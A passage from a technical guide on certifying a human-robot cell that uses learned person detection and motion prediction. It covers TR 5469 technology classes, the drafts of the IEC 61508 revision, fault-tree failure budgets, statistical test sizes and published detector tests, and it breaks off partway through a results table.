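Braband and Schäbe trace the entry to its explanation in Part 7, which describes AI that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them, and supports maintenance and supervision. In the robot cell, this would be a program that detected a defective memory module in the vision computer and automatically rearranged the remaining software. The next entry in the table, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same rating. Both techniques change the control system in response to its own faults, which makes its behaviour hard to predict when a fault has already occurred.

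The person detector's normal task is to find people while everything is intact, so the entry doesn't prohibit it, but doesn't approve it either. A sceptic can fairly object that the reason for the entry, unpredictable behaviour, also applies to neural networks. Braband and Schäbe answer that this behaviour can be predicted statistically, but such predictions are only as good as the data behind them. TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

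### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does in the safety system (the usage level) and by how well existing methods can show that it is safe. The examples in the right-hand column apply the definitions to the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, automated decisions possible | Detector and predictor that determine whether the arm stops |
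| A2 | Part of the safety system, no automated decisions | Network that checks the camera lenses for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, automated decisions by the resulting function possible | Tool that writes code for the stop check |
| B2 | Used only in development, no automated decisions by the resulting function | Tool that drafts the text of a warning display |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Planner that keeps the arm away from the worker, so that it has to stop less often |
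| D | Not part of the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect | Network that recognises parts on its own computer |

If the cell reaches PL d only because the diagnostic network that checks the lens catches most camera faults, that network is critical to safety. The assessor should then judge it more strictly than if it were one of many diagnostics.

The technology class describes the available evidence:

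- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and no known methods close the gap.

For class II at usage levels A1 to C, the report calls for an appropriate set of requirements. For class III at those levels, it states that no suitable set was known in 2024, when the report was published. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are sufficient for every class because the separation protects the safety function.

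Parts of one system can fall into different classes. The software libraries and compiled code that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III. A simple model whose parameters engineers set by hand can also be class I. The fixed approach speed of 1.6 metres per second is such a model, so replacing it with a learned forecast moves the prediction out of class I, the class that existing standards cover.

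The class of a trained model also depends on its application, since the additional methods work better in some settings than in others. A network that detects four trained workers under constant lighting might be class II, but the same network might be class III in a hall open to visitors if the developers had no credible way to test it for everyone who could enter.

At levels A1 to C, the classification allows learning only during development. This excludes a predictor that keeps adapting to each worker's habits during production, because the adaptation would make it different from the version the developers tested.

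TR 5469 leans towards the view that a model's errors are systematic failures, because it extends the catalogue of measures against such failures to suit AI. It also allows a model's acceptance criteria to include numerical thresholds, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty, as long as they form part of an overall safety argument.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has adopted the three classes in its revision of IEC 61508, where they are called "software technology classes". The 2025 draft of Part 4, which covers terminology, defined them. The draft of Part 1 applied the standard to class I without further conditions, but to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that was still in preparation. That clause did not mention class III.

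The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is worded more broadly than Part 1. The version that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment includes all three classes in its scope and refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. But Part 3 can only be used with Part 1, so a developer of a class III model can't safely rely on the broader wording. IEC also stated in that draft that its AI provisions only refer to outside guidance. The new annex on data-driven systems covers configurable parameters, not machine learning.

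A note in the draft of Part 1 allows a SIL for the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a vision computer suitable for SIL 2 even if the detector on it belonged to class III. The rating would cover random faults in the processor and memory, for example, but not the detector's ability to find a kneeling worker. The buyer should ask which parts of the product the SIL covers.

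The vote on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the entry for the final Part 1, still lists the clarification on AI among the main changes but omits the conditions for each class. IEC's list of changes for the final Part 3 does not mention AI. Both parts were still in development when the vote closed, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a British industry group, puts publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition, which has no technology classes, remains in force.

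TS 22440 is the work of a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety, as BSI explains. It has three parts, with these recorded stages:

- **Part 1, requirements:** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records it as a new project on 6 May 2024. DIN, the German standards body, began a corresponding national project on 26 February 2025.
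- **Part 2, guidance:** ISO/IEC registered it on the same day as Part 1.
- **Part 3, examples:** The comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

Part 1 matters most for the robot cell because it is meant to contain the additional requirements for class II. Before planning an assessment around it, the designer should check which stage it has reached and agree on the exact version with the assessor.

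### What to write down before calculating

A failure rate for the learned chain means little unless the assessor has first recorded what it covers. The assessor may be a colleague from outside the project or, where European law requires it, an independent body. For the example cell, the record needs these entries:

1. **The event that counts.** Unlike a welded contactor, a three-second miss ends by itself, so it is reasonable to count it only if the arm should have stopped during those seconds. It then counts whether or not the arm touched the worker. The narrower definition of Thumm and colleagues would give a lower figure for the same system.
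2. **The treatment of each type of error.** Known gaps, such as missing postures, go back to the developers. Misses without an identifiable cause go into the measured rate. For situations outside the operating domain, such as a visitor in the cell, the record names the measure that prevents them, for example a locked door.
3. **The usage level and technology class of each component,** with reasons. In this cell the detector and predictor are both at level A1. If the assessor places either of them in class III, there is no recognised set of requirements for it, and the designer has to change the design before measuring anything.
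4. **The operating domain.** This includes the lighting, the clothing, the postures and how often workers approach the arm, because the rate changes with all of them.
5. **The exact version of both models.** After retraining, the old figure no longer applies until someone has shown that it still holds.
6. **The standards and their editions.** A claim under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 cannot cite the technology classes of the third as if they were already in force.
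7. **The status of the resulting figure.** The record states whether the model's error rate uses up part of the failure-rate budget or serves only as test evidence alongside the hardware PFH.

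## Converting the hourly target into error rates and test quantities

Tests of a person detector count missed people, so a developer can't directly test it against a target of "less than one dangerous failure per million hours". The developer first has to convert the target into an allowed probability of error per image or per approach by a worker. That probability also determines how much testing is needed to show that the detector meets the target.

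### The conversion formula

The rate of dangerous failures from model errors is the product of three factors:

PFH = n × p × d

Here n is the number of decision cycles per hour, p is the probability of a model error in one cycle, and d is the probability that such an error leads to the event being counted. Thumm and colleagues used a formula of this kind in their estimate for a whole chain. In the example cell, the count includes every failure to stop when required, not only contact with the worker, so d is larger and the limit on p is stricter.

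With 900,000 stop checks an hour, the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶ per hour would allow an error probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per check if every error were dangerous.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same relation for any program that runs periodically. If the program fails with probability p on each input and receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

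P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

For small values this reduces to K × t × p. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in ten hours must therefore fail on fewer than 2.8 in 10¹⁵ inputs. The formula assumes that p stays constant.

### Exposure, the arm's position and the duration of errors

Most errors in the cell are harmless because the worker is out of reach or the arm is moving elsewhere. Suppose the worker is within reach for five minutes an hour, and the arm's path leads into the worker's space for a fifth of that time. The arm must therefore stop, or stay stopped, for one minute an hour. If each occasion lasts six seconds, there are ten an hour, which matches the number of crossings in the earlier risk calculation.

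| What the designer counts | Number per hour | Allowed probability of a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| All stop checks | 900,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Stop checks in the critical minute | 15,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Pairs of camera images in the critical minute | 1,500 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Approaches that require a stop | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Counting 15,000 checks instead of 900,000 is valid only if errors are no more frequent in the critical minute than at other times. That is doubtful, because an arm close to the worker can block a camera's view. If all errors fell within that minute, d would be 1 and the designer would gain nothing from the worker's absence during the other 59 minutes. The error rate therefore must be measured in tests with the worker near the moving arm.

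The conversion from stop checks to images accounts for how long each forecast stays in use. The cameras deliver a new pair of images every 40 milliseconds, so about ten successive checks rely on the same forecast, and an error in that forecast makes them all wrong.

The designer can also make short errors harmless. For example, the software could keep a worker's last known position for 0.12 seconds after it stops detecting them, and the designer could add this time to the reaction time in the separation formula. If the worker moves at 1.6 metres per second and the arm at 1.0, this adds 0.31 metres to the required separation, but up to three missed images in a row no longer count as a dangerous failure.

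### A fault tree for the learned chain

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works back to its possible causes. In aviation, engineers normally include only hardware failures in the calculation. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) also includes a neural network's insufficient performance as a cause with its own probability, because the network gives wrong answers as often as it receives the images that trigger them.

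In the robot cell, the top event is that the arm keeps moving when it should have stopped. Any one cause in the table is enough to produce it. The table divides the PL d ceiling of 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours among these causes, and the last column converts the learned chain's shares into error rates per approach, assuming ten approaches an hour.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Failures per billion hours | At most one in |
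|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | The chain finds nobody for longer than 0.12 seconds | 300 | 33 million approaches |
| Wrong position | The chain finds the worker but puts a joint outside its stated uncertainty | 150 | 67 million |
| Wrong forecast | The present position is right, but the worker moves out of the prediction set | 200 | 50 million |
| Late output | The forecast is right but arrives too late for the stop check | 50 | 200 million |
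| *Learned chain in total* | | *700* | *14 million* |
| Cameras and vision computer | Random hardware failure | 180 | |
| Controller, modules and contactors | Random hardware failure | 20 | |
| Reserve | | 100 | |

Testers assign each error to the first step in the chain that went wrong. If the detector places an elbow half a metre too far left and this makes the forecast wrong, they record the error as a wrong position. Without this rule, testers could count the same event twice, or leave it out because each team considered it the other's problem.

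The division is a design decision. Missed persons get the largest share because the predictor can't forecast the movement of someone the detector hasn't found. Late outputs get the smallest because a simple timer can stop the arm whenever a forecast is too old, so most late outputs cause only a harmless stop. The conventional parts need only about 12 of the 20 allocated to them.

The software's design also affects how errors combine within a branch. Triangulation requires a joint to be detected in both images, so if either camera misses it, the chain cannot calculate its position. If the software then treats the space as empty, one miss is enough to cause a dangerous failure. If it instead stops the arm whenever only one camera detects a person, a dangerous failure requires both cameras to miss the worker.

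### Why consecutive images are not separate trials

A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 64 millimetres between consecutive images, and a kneeling worker hardly moves at all. The detector therefore receives nearly identical images, and if it makes an error in one, it usually repeats it in the next. The predictor's inputs overlap even more, since 49 of its 50 input poses were also used for the previous forecast.

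This matters a great deal when the designer relies on errors being short. Suppose the detector misses the worker in 1% of images, and four misses in a row are dangerous. A six-second approach contains 150 images. If the misses were independent, about 1.5 approaches in a million would contain such a run. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, with the overall miss rate still at 1%, about one approach in nine would.

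Counting failures per event avoids this problem. When the detector misses the kneeling worker for three seconds, the chain is wrong in 75 pairs of images and 750 stop checks, but the arm fails to stop once. If this happens once in ten million approaches, the detector meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. Its miss rate per image is then 5 × 10⁻⁸, 75 times the per-image limit in the first table, because each missed image counts as a separate dangerous failure under that limit.

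The designer should therefore set the limit per approach and use the miss rate per image only as a guide during development. Testers then need recordings of complete approaches, since single images can't show how long misses last.

### From a system target to a model requirement

Pai's example shows how to derive a requirement per image and where the derivation becomes uncertain. The system warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "no entry" sign. An earlier study used a fault tree to set the limit for missed signs at 4 in 10,000 flights. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit for each taxi operation is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The target is modest because the pilots remain the main safeguard.

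The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the images were independent, the probability of failure would be

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where p is the miss rate per image and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of at most 0.1, for which the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A system target of 2 in 10,000 thus becomes a requirement that an ordinary detector can meet.

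Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. A network that detects nine signs out of ten in every image that shows them, and never detects the tenth, would meet the requirement of 0.1 per image. But the system would fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. According to Pai, the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and developers must verify all of them on real image sequences, including the original limit per taxi operation. Testing against that limit is essential because it is the only test that the network in this example would fail.

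BMW's method for its first Level 3 system starts from situations on the road. Level 3 means that the car drives itself under stated conditions, here motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate the rate of injuries in each hazardous situation as

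rate of injury = rate of the situation × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each of the three probabilities assumes that the preceding events have happened. In one example, with figures chosen for illustration, a stationary vehicle blocks part of the lane once every 50 hours of operation. A car that fails to react always hits it, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the company allows 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this situation, the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters.

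By Werling and colleagues' estimation method, showing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. They therefore use camera, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) as three separate channels, and the car brakes if at least two of them signal for it. In a test of 1,000 re-enacted encounters, the three channels miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. If their misses are independent, the combined probability of failure is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would take some 100,000 encounters. The result is still 22 times the allowed value, so the example system needs more data or a better design.

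### The objection that requirements come too early

Developers can object that nobody can set definite requirements for a model at the start of a project. Before training, they don't know which miss rate is achievable, how long misses will last, or which situations will be difficult. A limit of one missed person in 33 million approaches may look precise but have no basis in what the model can do.

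The objection is right about requirements per image, because the conversion from approaches to images depends on how misses cluster, and developers can measure that only once they have a model. But the limit per approach follows from the risk assessment and the frequency of approaches, whatever the model, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Werling and colleagues deal with the uncertain part by making the early budgets provisional. At the start of the project, each situation receives a share of the total allowed risk. During development, the team replaces assumptions with data and can move shares between situations. In the example of the blocked lane, a simulation with measured errors gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the budget for the entire system (1.5 × 10⁻⁷). Even the whole budget would not cover this situation, so the team changes the design to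 limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

The robot cell's designer can do the same, as long as the total stays fixed and the shares are final before the acceptance test begins. Otherwise, someone could move the reserve to whichever branch had just failed its test.

### How much failure-free testing a rate needs

If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a failure-free test would have had only a 5% chance:

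e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

By the rule of three, a test must run for three million hours without a dangerous failure to support a claim of less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A single cell would need 342 years of continuous operation, and a thousand cells each running 4,000 hours a year would need nine months. The required total rises to 4.7 million hours if one failure occurs and 6.3 million if two occur.

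The same rule applies to single trials. Demonstrating Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation requires 15,000 operations without a missed sign. In the robot cell, demonstrating 10⁻⁷ per approach requires 30 million failure-free approaches. This rises to 43 million if the learned chain must stay within its own allocation of 700 failures per billion hours. Showing that missed persons alone stay within their allocation of 300 per billion hours would require 100 million.

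Some published figures use other conventions. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which is its expected value after the test if all values were considered equally likely beforehand. Two million failure-free trials give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but showing with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than that takes six million. Braband and Schäbe ask for three million failure-free hours in operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure follows from the rule of three and the SIL 4 ceiling of 10⁻⁸, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times what the SIL 1 ceiling requires. They add that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice.

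A test cell can save time by skipping the wait between approaches. At one approach every six seconds, 30 million approaches take 50,000 hours, which ten test cells running day and night would finish in about seven months. Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing helps with systems that receive few inputs, but point out that testers must also determine whether each output was correct. In the cell, that requires a second measuring system that locates the worker more reliably than the cameras do. The approaches must also resemble those in real production, and nobody can realistically stage 30 million of them with people who behave as they would at work.

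### Effective sample size

The rule of three requires independent trials. For correlated data, the effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would determine the error rate equally well. If the data come in groups of equal size, it is

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of observations, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two observations in the same group. With ρ = 0 every observation counts in full, and with ρ = 1 each group counts once.

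Suppose testers record 1,000 approaches of 150 images each. If errors within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the 150,000 images provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. A test report that gave 150,000 as its sample size would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 75.

Approaches can be correlated too, because a detector that has trouble with one worker's overalls will have trouble with them all day. If four workers make 250 approaches each, even a correlation of 0.05 between approaches by the same worker makes the 1,000 approaches equivalent to only about 74 independent ones. Adding workers would help far more than adding approaches by the same workers. With 100 workers making ten approaches each, the effective number would be about 690.

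If the detector misses twenty kneeling approaches in a row after a spill of screws, all twenty count towards the failure rate, but they provide little more evidence of how often such episodes happen than a single observation would.

If a test produces no failures, the tester cannot estimate ρ from it and has to either assume a value or, more simply, count each approach once and spread the approaches over many people, clothes, tasks and times of day.

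### The case against testing for very low rates

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests of software, and highly recommends them for validation at SIL 4, but Part 7 includes the caveat that they can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Butler and Finelli, then at NASA, argue that this difficulty has no statistical solution. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average time to a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

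They also examine whether developers can find and correct faults until a trend predicts the required reliability. In an experiment by other researchers, removing faults from a program reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth fault. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight target, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

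These examples concern much lower failure rates than the robot cell needs. Butler and Finelli call rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and those from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate, so the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶ is in the moderate range. By their argument, a purely statistical claim for PL d would require many hours of operation, but a manufacturer with a thousand cells could collect them. For PL e, the same manufacturer would need 30 million hours, which would take seven and a half years to collect.

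Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a failure-free test says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is therefore 50%. The observer would need 19 failure-free years to be 95% sure of another.

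Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but an observer would need a lot of it. Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably run a million hours without failure, the observer must essentially have believed so from the start. A good development record justifies only modest confidence. If a company has used the same method for n products and all n met their targets, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

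### A reply from conservative Bayesian inference

In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor states before testing how plausible each possible failure probability is, then updates these beliefs with the test results. Few assessors can justify such a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can justify and use the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

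In the robot cell, suppose the assessor wants to claim that the chain fails on fewer than b = 10⁻⁷ of approaches. From the development records, the assessor has confidence θ that the true value is no higher than ε = 10⁻⁸. The least favourable distribution puts this share of belief exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the test. After n approaches without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

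θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 90%, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 8.3 million approaches, instead of the 30 million required by the rule of three. With θ = 70% it takes 23 million, and with θ = 50% it takes 33 million, slightly more than the rule of three. Development evidence can therefore shorten the test considerably only if it is strong.

Strong evidence is hard to find for a learned chain. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence would require eight earlier products from the same process, each demonstrated to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁸ per approach, but a developer with a first product has no such record.

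The calculation also assumes that approaches fail independently with a constant probability, and that the test approaches are a random sample of those in real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* argues that the conservative method does not need the first assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, keep that assumption and derive the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, the quantity Littlewood and Strigini asked about. A test that leaves out kneeling workers would still give the assessor a misleading result, even with a conservative calculation.

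### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose a thousand cells have run for two million hours without a dangerous failure, and then the detector misses a kneeling worker. The developers add images of kneeling workers and retrain the network. The two million hours were recorded with the old network, and the new one may make errors that the old one didn't.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem for ordinary software. A correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit to the harm it could do. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the correction. In a strict statistical claim, the count of failure-free hours therefore restarts at zero.

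Recordings can save part of the effort. Werling and colleagues store the sensor data from their test-track experiments together with the true positions, so they can run each new software version on the same data. In the robot cell, the developers could replay every recorded approach through the new network and compare its errors with the old one's. This works for the detector and the predictor, but the recorded worker can't react to an arm that now moves differently.

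The recordings also lose their value as evidence if developers use them to improve the network. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate and restricting the developers' access to it. The images of the kneeling worker, for example, can go into training or into the acceptance test, but not both.

Frequent updates can make the statistical claim impossible to support. If the manufacturer retrains the network every three months, a thousand cells each running 4,000 hours a year accumulate one million hours on each version, a third of what is needed to show that the failure rate is below the PL d ceiling.

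## Measuring how often perception fails

In the fault tree for the example cell, missed persons have the largest share of the failure-rate budget. That share is 300 failures per billion hours, or at most one miss in 33 million approaches. To compare a real detector with this limit, testers fix the operating domain, define a miss, collect independent recordings, count the misses and calculate an upper confidence limit on the miss rate.

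### Fixing the operating domain

The testers first describe the operating domain in terms they can check. For the example cell, the description might allow at most two adults, lighting between 300 and 1,000 lux, grey or blue overalls, and five postures: standing, reaching, bending, kneeling and sitting. The testers also need to know how often each posture occurs, which they could estimate by observing people at the tray for a few weeks.

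Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, recommend dividing the domain into many small parts, which gives testers a list of cases to check. For each part, developers check whether the training data represent it and whether the model performs well enough there. In the cell, one part would be "kneeling in grey overalls in front of the grey fixture".

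### What sensor standards add

Manufacturers of light curtains and laser scanners follow the IEC 61496 series. IEC TS 61496-4-3 is its specification for vision-based protective devices that use stereo cameras. IEC describes the series as clear but limited, covering only typical indoor industrial conditions and the detection of objects whose geometry and reflectivity represent parts of an adult's body.

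A stereo device can pass such a test because it measures where surfaces are and can stop the machine for anything large enough. A good learned person detector, however, should ignore a forearm-sized cylinder held in front of the cameras, so the test is weak evidence of whether it would detect a real forearm.

IEC TS 62998-1, published in 2019, is broader and covers any sensor technology used to protect people, including combinations of sensors. IEC is turning it into a full standard, IEC 62998-1, and the vote on the draft closed on 1 May 2026. According to IEC, the document is needed because IEC 61508, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 give too little guidance on whether a sensor still detects people under difficult environmental conditions.

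The draft defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the limits of use the manufacturer specifies. The manufacturer therefore has to state which classes of object the sensor detects, by which physical properties, in which zone and under which environmental influences. A detection that comes after the stated response time also counts as a failure to danger.

The draft also sets numerical limits on the loss of detection capability from environmental interference, and an annex lists the demand rates they are based on. It sets minimum probabilities for a sensor's decisions and for the intervals around its measurements. For the robot cell, these requirements lead to tests with glare, dust, dirty lenses and vibration, which developers of vision models often omit. The designer would have to add postures and clothing as properties of the object class "person", because the network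 can misread an image even from a camera in perfect condition.

### Defining a miss

The definition of a perception failure must specify which person or body part counts, at what distance, and how long the detector must miss it. For the example cell, the definition could be that, during an approach, part of the worker's body is within 1.79 metres of the moving arm and the detector reports no person there for more than 0.12 seconds.

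The distance is the protective separation distance of 1.48 metres plus the 0.31 metres for bridging short gaps in detection. The words "at that place" are needed so that mistaking a coat on a hook for a person does not count as detecting the worker.

Whether an undetected hand counts as a perception failure depends on the intrusion distance in the separation formula. The cell's intrusion distance is only 0.20 metres, less than the length of a forearm and hand, so a detector that finds the trunk but not the outstretched hand has missed the worker. Finding the trunk would be enough if the designer had allowed for a full arm's reach.

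### Why average precision and accuracy do not answer the question

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of people that the detector finds. A lower confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds.

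The cell runs at one threshold, so its behaviour at the others is irrelevant. The score also combines false alarms, which only waste production time, with misses, which can lead to someone losing a finger. And it usually treats each image separately, so it doesn't measure how long a miss lasts.

Suppose a test set shows 10,000 people, 100 of them kneeling. A detector that finds everyone except the kneeling people, without false alarms, has an average precision of 0.99. A second detector misses 3% of people and has an average precision of 0.97, but it is the safe one because it misses them only in single images and the software fills every gap.

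Overall accuracy is even less useful. The worker in the example is within reach for five minutes an hour, so a program that always reports an empty cell is right 92% of the time.

### Collecting independent test data

Testers need recordings of people's complete approaches, on days and in clothes that do not appear in the training data. If they instead split the images at random, the test set may contain an image taken 40 milliseconds after a nearly identical one in the training set. The test then counts it as a success when the detector recognises a scene it was trained on.

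They also need to know where the worker really was. People who label the camera images by hand can overlook a worker in grey overalls in front of a grey fixture, just as the detector does, and the detector's miss is then not counted. The risk is greater when labellers only correct boxes that a detector has proposed, because nothing draws their attention to a person without a box.

Suppose a test of 10,000 approaches contains five such cases and no other misses. The testers would report zero misses and an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, although the detector failed five times. A second measuring system, such as reflective markers on the worker's clothes tracked by separate infrared cameras, avoids this error because it does not depend on contrast in the camera image. The markers could make the worker easier for the detector to recognise, so the testers should also check a sample of approaches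 without them.

### Counting misses and calculating the limit

If testers find k misses in n independent approaches, the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss probability p is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

For zero misses in 10,000 approaches, this reduces to (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, matching the rule of three. The table gives this and other results as hourly rates, assuming ten approaches an hour.

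| Misses in 10,000 approaches | Observed share | Upper 95% limit | Upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0047 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.017 |

Even the perfect result is compatible with one missed worker every 334 hours. That rate is 3,000 times the PL d ceiling and 10,000 times the share that the fault tree allows for missed people. A test of this size can expose a poor detector, but it can't show that a detector meets either limit.

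The result for rare postures is weaker still. If the testers sample approaches as they occur in production, the same 10,000 might divide like this:

| Posture | Share of approaches | Number in the test | Upper 95% limit after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or reaching | 90% | 9,000 | 0.033% |
| Bending | 7.5% | 750 | 0.40% |
| Kneeling | 2% | 200 | 1.5% |
| Kneeling, partly hidden by a box | 0.5% | 50 | 5.8% |

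Up to one kneeling approach in 67 could therefore fail without contradicting the test results. Testers can record a higher proportion of kneeling approaches than occurs in production, then weight each posture's result by its real frequency. If half of the 10,000 approaches were by kneeling workers, the limit for kneeling would fall from 1.5% to 0.06%. The limit for the other postures would roughly double, also to 0.06%, which would weaken the overall figure.

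Clothing needs the same treatment, and it can change without any change to the software. If the company issues dark winter jackets in November and every test took place in summer, the recorded miss rate no longer applies to the cell.

### A camera-based test in a robot cell

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) reported how often detection failed in a setting close to the example. They compared four learned methods on images from a colour camera that also measures depth. Two located the whole body, one by drawing a box around it and one by tracing its outline. The other two located individual body parts. A motion-capture system with markers on the subject's body supplied the true positions.

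Each measurement lasted three minutes and produced about 1,000 samples. A sample counted as failed if the method returned no position, or a depth below 0.5 or above 8 metres. The box method never failed while the subject stood or sat, but it failed in 3% of samples when the subject walked sideways at 3.5 metres from the camera, and in 7% when the subject lifted a box. The outline method had no failures in any measurement, but its longest delay was 559 milliseconds, compared with 370 for the box method, and a longer delay increases the separation distance.

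Individual body parts were much harder to find. One method lost the right upper arm in 31% of samples when the subject stood only 2.5 metres away, and the other lost the left forearm in 41% when the subject sat with outstretched arms at 5.5 metres. These are the body parts that reach into the tray. Bricher and Müller note that the recognition approach found no body at all in certain poses.

In a screw-tightening task, the best method shortened the robot's cycle from 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner to 22.8 seconds. The evidence for this gain is much better developed than the evidence on misses. The study used one subject, one task and ten repetitions per method, without statistical tests. Bricher and Müller present it as a feasibility study rather than a deployable safety system.

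They suggest that the failure percentages can serve as a basis for estimating reliability figures such as MTTF_D. They did not report how often a failure coincides with a need to stop or how long it lasts, and the conversion needs both. With 1,000 samples in three minutes, the samples are 0.18 seconds apart, so even when only one sample fails, the failure may have lasted longer than the 0.12 seconds that the example cell can bridge. A result of 0% in 1,000 samples also does not support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, because all the samples come from one person in one recording.

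### Whether a target met in one condition holds in another

A detector's measured performance under good conditions may not carry over to other conditions. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung tested whether it does for detectors that find cars in LiDAR data. For each of two public collections of recorded drives, KITTI and nuScenes, they trained four networks of the same design from different random starting values and kept a detection only if at least three of the four agreed on it.

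The software rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Their performance target requires the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame to stay below a limit. They chose the threshold on data from one condition and applied it unchanged in another, switching in both directions between near and far, clear weather and rain, and the two collections. They then used a statistical test to determine whether the target was met, was missed, or could not be judged from the available data.

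The table lists four of these changes. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change of condition | Share of wrong detections before rejection | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
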